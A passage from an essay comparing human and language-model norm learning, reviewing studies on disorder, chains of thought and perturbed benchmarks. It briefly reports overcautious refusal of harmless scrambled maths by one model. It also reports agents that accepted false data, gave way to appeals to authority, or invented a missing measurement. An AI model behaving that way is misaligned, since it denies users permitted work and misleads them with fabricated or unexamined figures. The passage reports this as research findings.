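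Whatever the cause, someone who chooses to push the man may still believe that killing is wrong. That norm conflicts here with the duty to save lives, and the language of the dilemma seems to affect which one people put first. The answers are judgments about imaginary cases, like those researchers collect from language models, so they don't show what anyone would do on a real footbridge.

### When other people break the rules

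Field experiments can show what people actually do. Kees Keizer, Siegwart Lindenberg and Linda Steg carried out several in the Dutch city of Groningen for *The Spreading of Disorder* (2008). In one, they attached flyers to the handlebars of bicycles parked in an alley with no litter bin. A sign on the wall prohibited graffiti. When the wall was clean, 33% of the cyclists littered with the flyer, compared with 69% when the wall had graffiti on it.

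In another experiment, Keizer and colleagues left an envelope sticking out of a postbox, with a five-euro note visible through its window. When the postbox was clean and there was no litter around it, 13% of passers-by stole the envelope. This rose to 27% when there was graffiti on the postbox and 25% when there was litter on the ground. Graffiti and theft break different norms, so people were not merely copying what they saw. Keizer and colleagues argue that signs of one broken norm weaken people's general concern to behave properly. People may also take disorder as a sign that nobody is watching, which would make theft seem less risky.

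These effects are large, but the researchers changed the scene and compared whoever came past, so they couldn't assign people to conditions at random. Marc Keuschnigg and Tobias Wolbring ran similar field experiments in Germany for *Disorder, Social Capital, and Norm Violation* (2015). They too found that broken norms encourage people to break others, but only when little was at stake. They also found some evidence that disorder has more effect in neighbourhoods with strong social ties, where it may be more surprising. The basic finding therefore has some independent support, but these studies don't show that minor disorder such as graffiti can undermine every moral norm.

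The philosophers Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, distinguish the pattern of behaviour that social pressure maintains in a community from what goes on in the minds of the people who follow it. Some may conform because they think other people know best, some because they want approval, and some because they believe the norm is right. A dirty street could easily change the behaviour of the first two groups without changing anyone's moral convictions.

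### Loss, narrower concern or a response to cues

Only the Ik case looks much like the loss of a norm, and its timing makes loss unlikely. Heine visited just 17 years after the famine, so many of the adults he met must have lived through it. If they had abandoned the norm of sharing in 1966, they would have had to take it up again remarkably quickly. They more likely kept the norm but could not or did not follow it while they were starving. To show transmission loss, researchers would need evidence that children who grew up during or after the famine never learned that they ought to share.

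The research on war is better explained by people changing whom a norm covers than by their losing the norm. Victims often still treat their own group well, sometimes better than non-victims do, while becoming more hostile to former enemies. But the norm itself may not have changed. Someone might believe it is just as wrong to cheat a former enemy as a neighbour, yet trust the enemy less because of what happened in the war. Games that record only how much people give can't distinguish a changed norm from reduced trust, so researchers would also have to ask people whom they think it is wrong to cheat.

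The Groningen experiments are the clearest examples of people responding to cues about what others do. A few marks on a wall are very unlikely to have changed what the cyclists had learned about littering, so their behaviour was probably a norm lapse. To be sure, the researchers would have had to ask the people who littered whether they thought it was wrong. The foreign-language effect doesn't belong in any of these groups, because people who answer differently in another language may hold the same norms, apply them to the same people and know nothing about what anyone else has chosen.

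## What language models inherit from human text, and how they differ from human learners

People pick up norms from relatives, teachers and neighbours who watch them and react, while a language model gets most of its norms from documents. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, argue that this makes a model a *cultural technology* that gives people access to what others have written, more like a library or a printing press than a person. Yiu and colleagues think it is a mistake to ask how intelligent a model is.

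They distinguish two ways of acquiring an idea. In transmission, a learner adopts what other people think or do, whether or not it is right. Children sometimes copy every step of a demonstration, even steps that have no effect. In truth-seeking, a learner observes, experiments and builds theories that evidence can contradict. A culture needs both, because there would be little worth copying if nobody discovered anything. Training a model to predict text, they argue, involves only transmission. If nine in ten documents on a subject repeat a myth, a model that repeats it nine times in ten has predicted the text as well as possible.

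In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) also compare models with markets and bureaucracies. A price condenses a lot of information about what people want and what things cost to make, so a buyer doesn't need to know the details. A model condenses writing in a similar way, and also loses detail. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is in effect drawing on the letters of thousands of earlier applicants. Farrell and colleagues expect models to be most accurate in situations common in their training data and least accurate in rare or new ones.

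Farrell and Shalizi give a reason for this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology* (2026). Training optimizes average performance, which means accepting worse results in rare situations in exchange for better results in common ones. Suppose 99 of every 100 questions are of a familiar kind. A change that raises accuracy on those by one percentage point and lowers it on the rest by fifty points still improves the average by about half a point. They add that a model may give no sign that a problem is unfamiliar. This prediction is about new problems, so it bears on transfer much more directly than Heyes's remark about fragility does.

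In the blog post *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), Shalizi applies the writer Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence and intellect to language models. For Barzun, intelligence belongs to individuals and dies with them, while intellect is the stock of methods, symbols and conventions, such as the alphabet, that a community hands down. Shalizi thinks that models hold stored intellect and do no reasoning or planning. They can answer new questions because training teaches them which contexts to treat as similar.

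### Teapots and blickets

Yiu and colleagues tested this view with problems about tools. In one, someone has to draw a circle without a compass and can choose a ruler, a teapot with a round bottom or a stove. People associate the ruler with a compass, but the teapot's bottom can be traced to make a circle. The researchers gave such problems to 42 children aged 3 to 7, 30 adults and five models available in 2023. They also asked which object goes best with the usual tool, which requires only familiar associations. The table shows the percentage of expected answers to each question.

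| | Which object goes with the usual tool? | Which object would do the job? |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 88 | 85 |
| Adults | 85 | 96 |
| GPT-4 | 83 | 76 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73 | 59 |
| Claude | 70 | 58 |
| FLAN-T5 | 75 | 46 |
| text-davinci-003 | 60 | 9 |

A random choice among three objects would be right 33% of the time, so text-davinci-003, at 9%, was not guessing at random. Something, presumably the association, led it to the wrong objects. GPT-4 did clearly worse than the adults, but judging by the published standard errors, its nine-point gap from the children could be due to chance. OpenAI released the two models less than four months apart, and the rise from 9% to 76% is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on what a model can learn from text. However, OpenAI had also trained GPT-4 on images and on people's ratings of its answers, and Yiu and colleagues could not tell which of these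 had helped.

A second set of experiments used a "blicket detector", a virtual machine that lights up and plays music when certain blocks, called "blickets", are on it. Sometimes one block is enough, and sometimes it takes a combination. The machine and the word are both new, so nobody can solve the problem by recalling how a familiar device works. Four-year-olds who were free to experiment worked out which blocks were blickets and got the machine to work. The researchers then gave ChatGPT and two Google models, PaLM and LaMDA, a written account of what the children had done and seen. The models did not find the general principle. The comparison is a little unfair, because the children could choose each test to resolve their own uncertainty, while the models had only records of other people's experiments. But some models cited the team's earlier blicket articles, which if anything should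 have helped them.

These results describe the models of 2023. AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics whose solutions nobody had written down, so the claim that such systems cannot discover anything no longer holds in general. The separate claim about where models get their habits can still be true. Yiu and colleagues had also allowed for an exception, since they thought reinforcement learning was closer to truth-seeking than text prediction.

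### Rationality as a local standard

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) model people as language models in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*. In their theory, a person makes sense of a situation by asking, usually without noticing, what someone like them does in such a situation, and then completes the pattern. One such pattern among many is to list the options and choose the one with the best expected consequences. Economists and engineers learn it from their teachers and expect it of one another, and a journal may reject a paper that departs from it. In this theory, being rational means reasoning in a way that one's community accepts as justified.

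The Hadza, for example, make very effective hunting bows, but many of their bow makers did not know about some of the trade-offs in the design, and most explained their choices by saying things like "it is the Hadza way". Similarly, the wheels in Lille got faster without the students understanding them any better.

Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms from implicit ones, much as Heyes does with her two layers. They compare an explicit norm to an instruction in a model's prompt, and an implicit one to a pattern in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. When the two conflict, behavior usually follows the implicit norm. Their example is a committed supporter of gun control who looks at figures on crime in cities with and without a ban. At a glance, the ban seems to have worked. The supporter knows to compare the ratios, does so, gets the opposite result, and then thinks of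 reasons to distrust the calculation. This is a norm lapse, and more training in arithmetic might make it worse, because people who are good with numbers can be better at finding such reasons.

If logic is itself a norm, something in the situation has to prompt a learner to use it. A learner who reasons poorly in an unfamiliar setting may therefore be able to apply the norm but have had no prompt to do so. This may be why people have trouble with the abstract rule about P and Q.

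The case for the theory as a whole is weaker. Leibo and colleagues argue that it is simpler than theories in which people maximise some measure of benefit, because it needs only one mechanism and nobody has to specify what people want. But a pattern-completer trained on a culture's writing stores that culture's preferences in billions of learned numbers, so the theory still relies on assumptions about what people want, and they are harder to inspect. The theory can also be made to fit almost any behaviour after the fact. And a community's approval doesn't determine whether a method works. A bridge can collapse even if all engineers approve of the method used to calculate its loads. Leibo and colleagues partly accept this, since they say that scientific communities developed standards that depend on feedback from the physical world.

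Wallis also starts from practices that people hand down, but looks at a different failure. Early chatbots could add two and three but not 21,412,717 and three. They had the small sums, which children learn by heart, but lacked the practice of using them to do large ones. Another model suggested putting glue on pizza, which Wallis attributes to its never having tasted glue. The two cases call for different remedies. Wallis suggests finding missing practices by recording in detail how people handle such tasks together, but has no experiments showing that supplying a practice would fix the failure.

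### Which documents a model draws on

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tried to find out what a model learns from text by tracing its answers to particular documents. They studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or finding the slope of a line through two points.

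The direct way to measure a document's influence would be to remove it, train the model again and see whether the answer changes. That is impossibly expensive for millions of documents, so the researchers estimated the result with an *influence function*:

influence of document x = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(x)

Here ∇L(x) is the rate at which the model's error on document x changes as the weights change, and ∇f is the same for the log-probability of the answer. H⁻¹ adjusts for how strongly the rest of the training data constrain each weight. A document has a large positive score if learning from it changes the weights in a way that makes the answer more likely. To check the scores, the researchers removed high-scoring examples from a fine-tuning set and retrained the model. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of examples at random.

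They then ranked 5 million documents by influence for each question and searched the top 500 for the answer. With the smaller model, they found it for 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the reasoning questions. With the larger model, they found it for 30% of the factual questions and none of the reasoning questions. The influential documents for reasoning questions tended to show a method instead. With the larger model, every one of the 20 slope questions had a document in its top 100 that explained how to calculate a slope, sometimes with a formula and sometimes in JavaScript. Documents that influenced the model on one slope question also tended to influence it on the others, even when the numbers differed. This pattern mostly disappeared when the researchers repeated the analysis with questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning.

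This is good evidence that the models were not simply looking up the answers to these problems, but weaker evidence of a general habit of careful thought. Documents that influenced answers to one kind of reasoning question mostly had no similar influence on another kind, so the models seem to have learned something closer to a collection of methods than a single norm. Ruis and colleagues also chose problems that the models got right at least 80% of the time. They examined only a sample of 5 million documents from the training data, so they could have missed rare documents that mattered more, though they consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic.

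Some useful training data is hardly cultural. *Procedural data* are sequences that a simple program generates, for instance by copying a string of symbols, and they describe nothing in the world. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that particular kinds of procedural data improve particular reasoning skills. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that models learn better from ordinary text, code or mathematics if they train on procedural data first, and that this holds in several fields and at several model sizes. It compares this to infants stacking blocks before they go on to harder things. If these findings are right, a model can get part of its ability to reason from patterns no community handed down, which somewhat weakens the premise that models inherit their reasoning from human culture.

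### Why writing out the steps helps

A chain of thought adds no new information, so it is not obvious why it should improve a model's answers. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) suggests that it helps because documents are local, meaning that each covers a few closely related things. An encyclopedia's page on France names Paris as the capital but may not mention the city's climate, which is described on the page about Paris. A model asked about the climate of France's capital can first write "the capital of France is Paris" and then join two facts that it never saw together.

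The same reasoning works for probabilities. Suppose that weather reports link heavy rain to a high river, traffic reports link a high river to a closed road, and no document links the rain to the road. If the river is high on 90% of rainy days, and the road closes on 80% of days when the river is high and 10% of days when it is not, then the chance of a closed road on a rainy day is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

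This holds as long as the rain affects the road only through the river. Without the middle step, a model can use little besides how often the road is closed in general.

Prystawski and colleagues proved for a simple case that reasoning through intermediate steps gives less biased estimates. They also trained small models on artificial worlds, each with 100 linked variables that could be on or off. In the local version, each training sample showed only variables close to one another in the network of causes. In a second version, the variables shown together were only weakly related, and in a third, each sample showed nearly all the variables. The researchers tested the models on pairs of variables that had never appeared together in training.

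Writing out intermediate variables helped a great deal after local training but made little difference after the other two kinds of training. A model trained on everything, including the test pairs, that answered directly needed more than three times as much training to do as well as a locally trained model that wrote out the intermediate variables. After training on variables that appeared together but hardly affected each other, the models had no reliable steps to chain and mostly based their answers on how common each outcome was.

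The result suggests that, when conditions change, a model should cope with a new combination of familiar links, however odd, but fail where a link is missing. But these artificial worlds contained only particular facts and no general principles such as "check each step", so the experiment explains why a chain of thought works but not why a model would use one to look for its own mistakes.

### Does reinforcement learning create habits or select them?

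In their Countdown experiment, Gandhi and colleagues studied four habits of this kind: checking, backtracking, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target (for instance, noticing that 75 is 25 × 3 and trying to make a 3). After they fine-tuned a model on examples of all four, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking and reduced the other two. But when the examples paired backtracking with only subgoal setting or only working backwards, that second habit survived. Reinforcement learning evidently kept the habits that were useful in this game, given the others available to the model.

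Training can also remove habits. Qwen, the model that checked its work from the start, stopped exploring these behaviours after training on examples with an empty chain of thought. Late in its ordinary training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and just tried one combination after another until one worked. Counting the written checks in that case would wrongly suggest that it had become less careful.

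Examples with wrong answers may have helped as much as correct ones because the model later learned, through rewards, when the habits led to a solution. The examples came from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so this inheritance from human text was indirect.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning mainly selects from what a model absorbed in pretraining or can produce reasoning the original model did not have, partly because they measure different things. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, the chance that it succeeds at least once in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose training raises p from 2% to 80%. The model seems to have gained an ability if it is judged on a single try, but the original model already had an 87% chance of finding a solution within 100 tries, so training seems to have made an existing ability reliable. Those who favour selection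 therefore compare the two models over many tries. If the original model catches up, or solves some problems that the trained one never does, they conclude that training narrowed the model's behaviour without adding to it.

However, success over many tries can make the original model look more capable than it is. There are 7,680 ways to combine four numbers with the four basic operations, using each number once. If only one of them gives the target number, a program that picks combinations at random still has a 73% chance of finding it in 10,000 tries, even though it can't reason. Those who think training creates something new look instead for problems that the original model fails on every try and the trained model solves. This test can underestimate the original model, because a model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries has a 90% chance of failing 100 times in a row. A better test would also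 check whether the trained model's method ever appears in the original model's chains of thought.

Gandhi and colleagues are close to the selection side, since they hold that training can strengthen only what appears in some successful attempts. That seems right for any single round of training, but each round changes the model that produces the next round's attempts, so a method that was out of reach at the start may become likely after several smaller changes. Selection can then build new things, as the cultural ratchet does in people. Their training was fairly short, at 250 rounds with four attempts at each puzzle, so new methods had little chance to develop this way.

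### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Whichever side is right, evidence about people applies only partly to models, because models learn so differently from children. Cuskley, Woods and Flaherty (2024), in *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition*, argue that models and people work differently even when they do similar things with language. Children learn by interacting with others and using all their senses, while models learn from vastly more text. Of the four differences that matter most for robustness, some increase it and others reduce it.

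A model has none of the social interests in the inborn "starter kit" that Heyes attributes to newborns. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* mentions an argument that training a model resembles evolution more than childhood, in which case pretraining might supply a kit of its own, but notes that no experiments bear on this yet. The lack may not matter much for reasoning norms, because the kit contains no special mechanism for reasoning and models evidently have strong general powers of learning. But it probably makes moral norms less robust. A person who has forgotten a rule may still follow it because they want approval or feel uneasy behaving oddly, while a model has no such inborn feelings to fall back on. A model also can't starve, though, so it is free of the hunger that lay behind the worst behaviour reported among the Ik.

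**Models learn from far more varied examples than people do.** This should make them more robust, at least on subjects that people write about. A child in a Delhi market learns to calculate with a few goods at one stall, while a model's training data contains the same arithmetic in recipes, invoices, textbooks and code. If varied practice helps a skill transfer, models have a large advantage. The benefit is smaller where there are few documents, as Farrell and Shalizi's trade-off implies, and where people don't write down how they got their result, as when mathematicians leave out their checks.

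**Practice on problems with checkable answers.** Developers can have a model attempt huge numbers of math and programming problems and reward it for each right answer. No school offers practice on that scale, and it should make norms such as checking a step more robust, since they are now tested against correct answers. It could weaken other norms, such as admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average. Moral questions have no answer key, so developers rely largely on people's ratings of a model's responses. Yiu and colleagues point out that outsiders know very little about those ratings, and that training on them may remove only the most obvious faults.

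**Models have no peers who enforce norms daily.** For Leibo and colleagues, a norm exists only as long as people encourage approved behavior and discourage disapproved behavior. When a child misapplies a rule in a new situation, someone will often correct them the same day. A user can correct a model too, but the correction normally doesn't change its weights, and Farrell and Shalizi note that developers update the largest models only at long intervals because training them is expensive. Without lasting correction, models should be less robust in new situations, where learners most need to be told that they have extended a rule wrongly. But infrequent updates should also protect what models have already learned. People who cycle past graffiti every day, like that in the Groningen alley, might gradually stop caring about litter. A bad example may lead a model astray for the rest of a conversation,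 but it doesn't change the weights unless developers train on it.

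## Tests that alter familiar problems given to models

Many perturbation tests of language models start from a school word problem. For example, Tom buys 4 boxes of pencils with 12 pencils in each, then gives 9 pencils to his sister. How many pencils does he have left? The answer is 4 × 12 − 9 = 39. A researcher might alter the problem in three ways:

- New names: Amina buys 4 boxes of crayons with 12 crayons in each, then gives 9 crayons to her cousin. The answer is still 39.
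- New numbers: Tom buys 7 boxes with 16 pencils in each, then gives away 25 pencils. The steps are the same, but the answer is now 87.
- An irrelevant clause: Tom buys 4 boxes of 12 pencils and gives 9 pencils to his sister, and 5 of the pencils he keeps are slightly shorter than the rest. The answer is still 39, but a model that finds a use for every number might say 34.

A model that fails when only the names change is probably relying on remembered wording. Changing the numbers also exposes a model that remembers the answer, but it can make the arithmetic harder. Adding an irrelevant clause tests whether the model can tell which information matters.

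### School problems with new details

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tried all three kinds of change. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of school mathematics problems, replaced the names and numbers with blanks, and filled each problem's blanks in 50 ways. They then tested 25 models, from small open ones to OpenAI's then-new o1-preview.

Most models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, though GPT-4o's drop was negligible. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The researchers suspected that some of the original problems had leaked into the models' training data, which would have inflated the original scores.

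Scores also varied between the 50 sets of new versions. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores differed by more than 12 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues found this troubling, since a pupil who understood the mathematics shouldn't do worse when the names change. But chance could produce a gap this large. If a model had a steady 80% chance of solving each problem, its lowest and highest scores across 50 sets of 100 problems would typically be about 71 and 89.

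The largest drops in accuracy came from adding irrelevant clauses to the problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday. The problem adds that five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average, which doesn't change the total of 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted them and answered 185. Clauses like this lowered the accuracy of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, by more than 65%, and even o1-preview did significantly worse. Some models still failed after seeing eight worked versions of the same problem without the extra clause.

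Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models of the time were incapable of genuine logical reasoning and were copying steps from their training data. The kiwi answers fit that explanation, but the models may instead have picked up a convention of school problems and applied it where it didn't hold. School problems rarely contain useless numbers, so anyone who has done hundreds of them learns to expect every number to have a purpose.

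### How many of the drops were real

A lower score on altered problems may be due to chance. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 original problems and 76 of the altered versions. It fails 8 problems that it solved before and solves 4 that it failed before. The other 88 results are the same, so they don't help to show whether the change made problems harder. If it made no difference, each of the 12 changed results would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 4, in either direction, is

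2 × (495 + 220 + 66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096 ≈ 0.39

The numbers in brackets are how many of the 4,096 possible sequences of 12 tosses have 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 heads. Researchers usually want this probability to be below 0.05, so a four-point drop of this kind is weak evidence. A split of 10 to 2 would meet that threshold, with a probability of about 0.04.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, applied stricter statistics to 20 of the open models that Mirzadeh and colleagues had tested. Because 50 versions of one hard problem are not 50 independent pieces of evidence, their analysis gave each original problem its own level of difficulty. They found a statistically significant effect in only 8 of the 20 models. Even that count may be slightly too high, since 20 separate tests at the 0.05 level would produce about one false positive if no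 model's performance had really changed.

Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase in the range. When Długosz and colleagues allowed for the larger numbers, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight models. If a model chooses the right numbers to multiply but gets the multiplication wrong, they count that as an arithmetic error rather than a failure of reasoning.

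The remaining difficulties varied from model to model. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a short program to do the calculation. Gemma-2b did as well on the new versions as on the originals when it first listed the known quantities and what it had to find. For Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the only explanation Długosz and colleagues could find was that the models had repeated patterns from their training data.

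This re-evaluation weakens the general claim about reasoning, but it doesn't show that the other 12 models were unaffected, because a real drop of a few points is easy to miss with only 100 original problems. Długosz and colleagues also didn't retest OpenAI's models or the irrelevant clauses, so the largest drops from 2024 still hold for the models of that time.

### Scrambled competition problems

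Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, rewrote harder problems in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. The problems came from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a demanding competition for American high-school students. Some versions swapped words for their opposites or added double negatives, such as "not not prime". Others reversed the order of the words, mixed two problems together letter by letter, or wrote the text back and forth across a grid. Every prompt except those with double negatives explained how to recover the original problem, which a person could have done with pen and paper.

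GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by an average of only 3% across the 13 versions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. Some open models did far worse, with average drops of 53% for Nemotron-7B and 47% for Qwen3-30B. These models handled changed words fairly well but often failed when the scrambling separated the letters of a word. When the text ran around the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron-7B wrote about 27,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem and solved none.

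This may have more to do with reading than with mathematics. Models take in text in chunks that often contain several letters, and mixing up the letters breaks up the familiar chunks. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 65% on the 2024 problems when the text ran up and down the columns of a grid, compared with 99% when it ran back and forth along the rows.

Golikov and colleagues also tested models without the need for decoding, by having them solve several ordinary problems in a single response and marking only the last one. All the open models they tested did worse on a problem that followed others than on the same kind of problem alone. The leading commercial models declined less. Part of the open models' weakness therefore seems to come from difficulty keeping track of a long piece of work, which also matters in tasks other than puzzles.

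Claude 4.6 Opus had an average drop of 52%, mostly because it refused to work on the scrambled problems. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters mistook the strange text for an attempt to get around its rules. If so, the model applied a rule about suspicious requests to harmless mathematics. The refusals do not show how many of the problems it could have solved.

### Chains of thought on new combinations

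Nobody outside a company knows exactly what its models trained on, so it is hard to say which problems are new to them. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided this difficulty in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by training small models from scratch on strings of letters. One operation shifted every letter 13 places along the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. The other moved the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA. The models had to apply two operations in a row and write the intermediate string before the answer.

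The models solved every problem that used a combination of operations they had seen in training. But after training on three of the four possible combinations, they solved about 0.01% of problems that used the fourth, even though they had practised each operation in the other combinations. They wrote the correct intermediate string every time, then got the answer wrong.

In another test, models learned to do the two operations in one order and then had to do them in reverse. They always wrote the wrong intermediate string but gave the right answer, because the order doesn't affect the result. A correct answer was therefore no evidence that a model had followed the instructions.

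The models also failed when strings were one letter longer or shorter than those in training. They quickly learned a new combination from further training in which only about 1.5 of every 10,000 examples showed it.

Zhao and colleagues argue that a chain of thought works only on problems close to the training data, and support this with a theorem:

error on new problems ≤ error in training + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

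Here B is the largest possible error on one problem and n is the number of training examples. Δ measures how different the new problems are from the training problems, from 0 if the two distributions are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. The inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ. It sets an upper limit on the error but doesn't imply that the error grows as the problems become less familiar. For an entirely new combination, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, twice the largest possible error, so the theorem gives no information about the cases in which the models failed most badly. The argument for a "mirage" therefore depends on the experiments.

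A later experiment had much better results. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small pretrained model, to carry out chains of operations on strings of Greek letters. The five operations included reversing a string and removing duplicates. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training only on three-step chains.

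| Steps in the test problem | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes out each step | 99 | 96 | 89 | 79 |
| Model gives only the answer | 76 | 30 | 11 | 5 |

The model clearly did better on longer problems when it wrote out the steps, but length still lowered its accuracy. If it had made mistakes at the same rate per step as on three-step problems, it would have got about 98% of the nine-step problems right, not 79%.

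Liang and colleagues also tested new combinations by training the model on one operation only on its own, never in a longer chain. With written steps, the model still solved 67% to 87% of nine-step problems, depending on which operation they had left out of the chains. Without written steps, it solved at most 10%. The average score on seven-step problems fell from 85% to 68% when the written steps no longer repeated the current string and the remaining operations.

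They proved that, for chains like these, the error on the whole problem is at most a constant times the sum of the errors on the individual steps. A model can therefore handle an unfamiliar combination of steps if it performs each one reliably, much as Prystawski and colleagues found with linked facts.

Ordinary pretraining may explain why Liang's model combined operations so much better than Zhao's, but Zhao and colleagues reported similar failures when they fine-tuned two larger pretrained models. Variety may also matter, because a model that sees five operations in many combinations may be more likely to learn each operation separately than one that sees two operations in three combinations. Neither team's experiments can distinguish between these explanations.

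### Scientific agents and faulty information

In all these tests, the model can trust the problem, even if the text is scrambled. Scientists often can't trust their material, which is why there are norms of checking data before using them, questioning doubtful premises, and pointing out when something is missing. In *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning*, Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow such norms when working as scientific agents, which solve a problem over several stages and may use tools.

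Researchers divided each of 620 problems in biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics into 3 to 13 stages, with later stages depending on earlier results. Eight models, released between February and August 2026, worked through ordinary versions of the problems and versions with one change. Of the 13 kinds of change, some were harmless, such as a different name for the same chemical, while others introduced false or misleading information.

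Lyu and colleagues used four measures:

- Task accuracy is the share of problems with the right final answer and scientifically valid working.
- Task progression is the share of stages in which the agent completes the current step and produces what it needs for the next.
- Information correctness is the share of stages in which the agent's facts and figures are right.
- Reasoning validity is the share of stages in which the result is right and the reasoning supports it.

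The last three cover only the stages from the change onwards. Claude Opus 5 and human experts marked the work without knowing which model had produced it, and a stage or problem passed only if both agreed. Claude Opus 5 was also one of the eight models tested, so these measures reduce the risk of favouritism.

The table shows the averages across all eight models for nine of the changes.

| Change | Accuracy without it (%) | Accuracy with it (%) | Fall in task progression (points) |
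|---|---|---|---|
| Different scientific terms | 89 | 84 | 1 |
| Missing condition | 87 | 65 | 6 |
| False premise | 94 | 68 | 1 |
| Wrong or unsupported citation | 94 | 83 | 1 |
| Corrupted data | 94 | 49 | 2 |
| Conflicting sources | 94 | 88 | 1 |
| Contradiction of an earlier result | 89 | 38 | 8 |
| Correlation presented as cause | 96 | 29 | 55 |
| Pressure from an authority | 89 | 36 | 30 |

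Corrupted data lowered accuracy by 34 to 53 points, depending on the model, while progression through the stages of the task fell by less than 4 points. In one example, an agent had to compare how common a certain type of genetic mutation was in two groups. Lyu and colleagues changed the label on one mutation in the table. The agent accepted the label and reported a difference of 6 percentage points when the true difference was 23. It still completed every stage, so checking only its progress would not have revealed the error.

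Average reasoning validity fell by only 14 points, because a few bad stages are enough to make a final answer wrong. If the drop came entirely from problems that the agents newly got wrong, then in those problems about three in ten of the stages after the change were faulty.

The accuracy figures probably make the agents look somewhat worse than they were, because only the original correct answer counted as a success. An agent that noticed the bad data and refused to give a figure would still fail. Few agents can have refused, since that would normally have lowered task progression too, and task progression hardly changed. Some may have mentioned a doubt and carried on. It is also unclear how much of the corruption the agents could have detected. An implausibly large measurement is suspicious in itself, but a wrong label may not be, and the published example doesn't show whether anything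 else in the data contradicted the label. Lyu and colleagues didn't give the problems to human scientists, who might also have trusted the table.

False premises are a fairer test, because an agent can check them against its existing knowledge. They lowered average accuracy from 94% to 68%, again with almost no effect on progression. The models that did best on ordinary problems did not always do best when a premise was false. GPT-5.6's accuracy fell from 96% to 65%, while Claude Opus 5's fell from 89% to 72%.

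In one of these problems, positive numbers in the evidence meant that a gene was more active in people with a disease, but an added premise was that negative numbers meant this. The agent followed the premise and gave −4.62 as the strongest effect, instead of 4.80. This was a mistake, but accepting a premise for the sake of argument is also a reasoning norm that schools teach. Luria's villagers, by contrast, would not reason from a claim they couldn't check. An agent needs both norms, and a way to tell whether it is doing an exercise or reporting a finding.

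The clearest example of a norm lapse involved correlation and causation. In a single experiment with no untreated comparison group, bacteria lost their resistance to an antibiotic after a chemical treatment. The agent correctly said that this did not show that the treatment had caused the change. At the next stage, Lyu and colleagues asked what causal effect the experiment demonstrated, and the agent broke the norm it had just stated by answering that the treatment had eliminated the resistance. This is one example, and the study doesn't report how often agents stated a norm before breaking it.

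Agents did much better with conflicting sources, which lowered accuracy by only 6 points. The correct figures were still available in these problems, and in the published example the researchers told the agent to reconcile the evidence. When a new figure contradicted an agent's own earlier result and there was no such instruction, average accuracy fell from 89% to 38%. This fits Leibo and colleagues' idea that something in the situation has to prompt a learner to apply a norm.

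An appeal to authority could also lead an agent to abandon a correct answer. One agent had calculated that a journey from Earth to Mars along half of an elliptical orbit takes 259 days. It changed its answer to 519 days after receiving a note claiming that a panel of senior experts counted the whole orbit as a one-way trip. Agents could also invent missing conditions. One that lacked a reference measurement for dating a piece of wood made up a figure instead of reporting that the measurement was missing.

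Agents seldom corrected an error once it had spread beyond the stage where it first appeared, and in 83% of these cases the error remained at the end.

### Which changes still matter

Superficial changes to a problem matter fairly little for the leading models of 2026. Changing the terms or units lowered the scientific agents' scores by about 5 points, and GPT-5.4 solved nearly as many scrambled problems as ordinary ones. None of the 2026 studies repeated the irrelevant-clause test on these models. The closest test mixed a second problem in with the first. This can't have lowered GPT-5.4's score much, since the model's average drop was small, but the prompt included an instruction to ignore the second problem.

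Layout and length matter more for smaller open models. Their failures are closer to failures of transfer, like those of the Delhi children who could give change at a stall but not do written subtraction. The models could solve the same mathematics in its usual form, and in Liang's experiment, writing out the steps removed much of the difficulty with longer problems.

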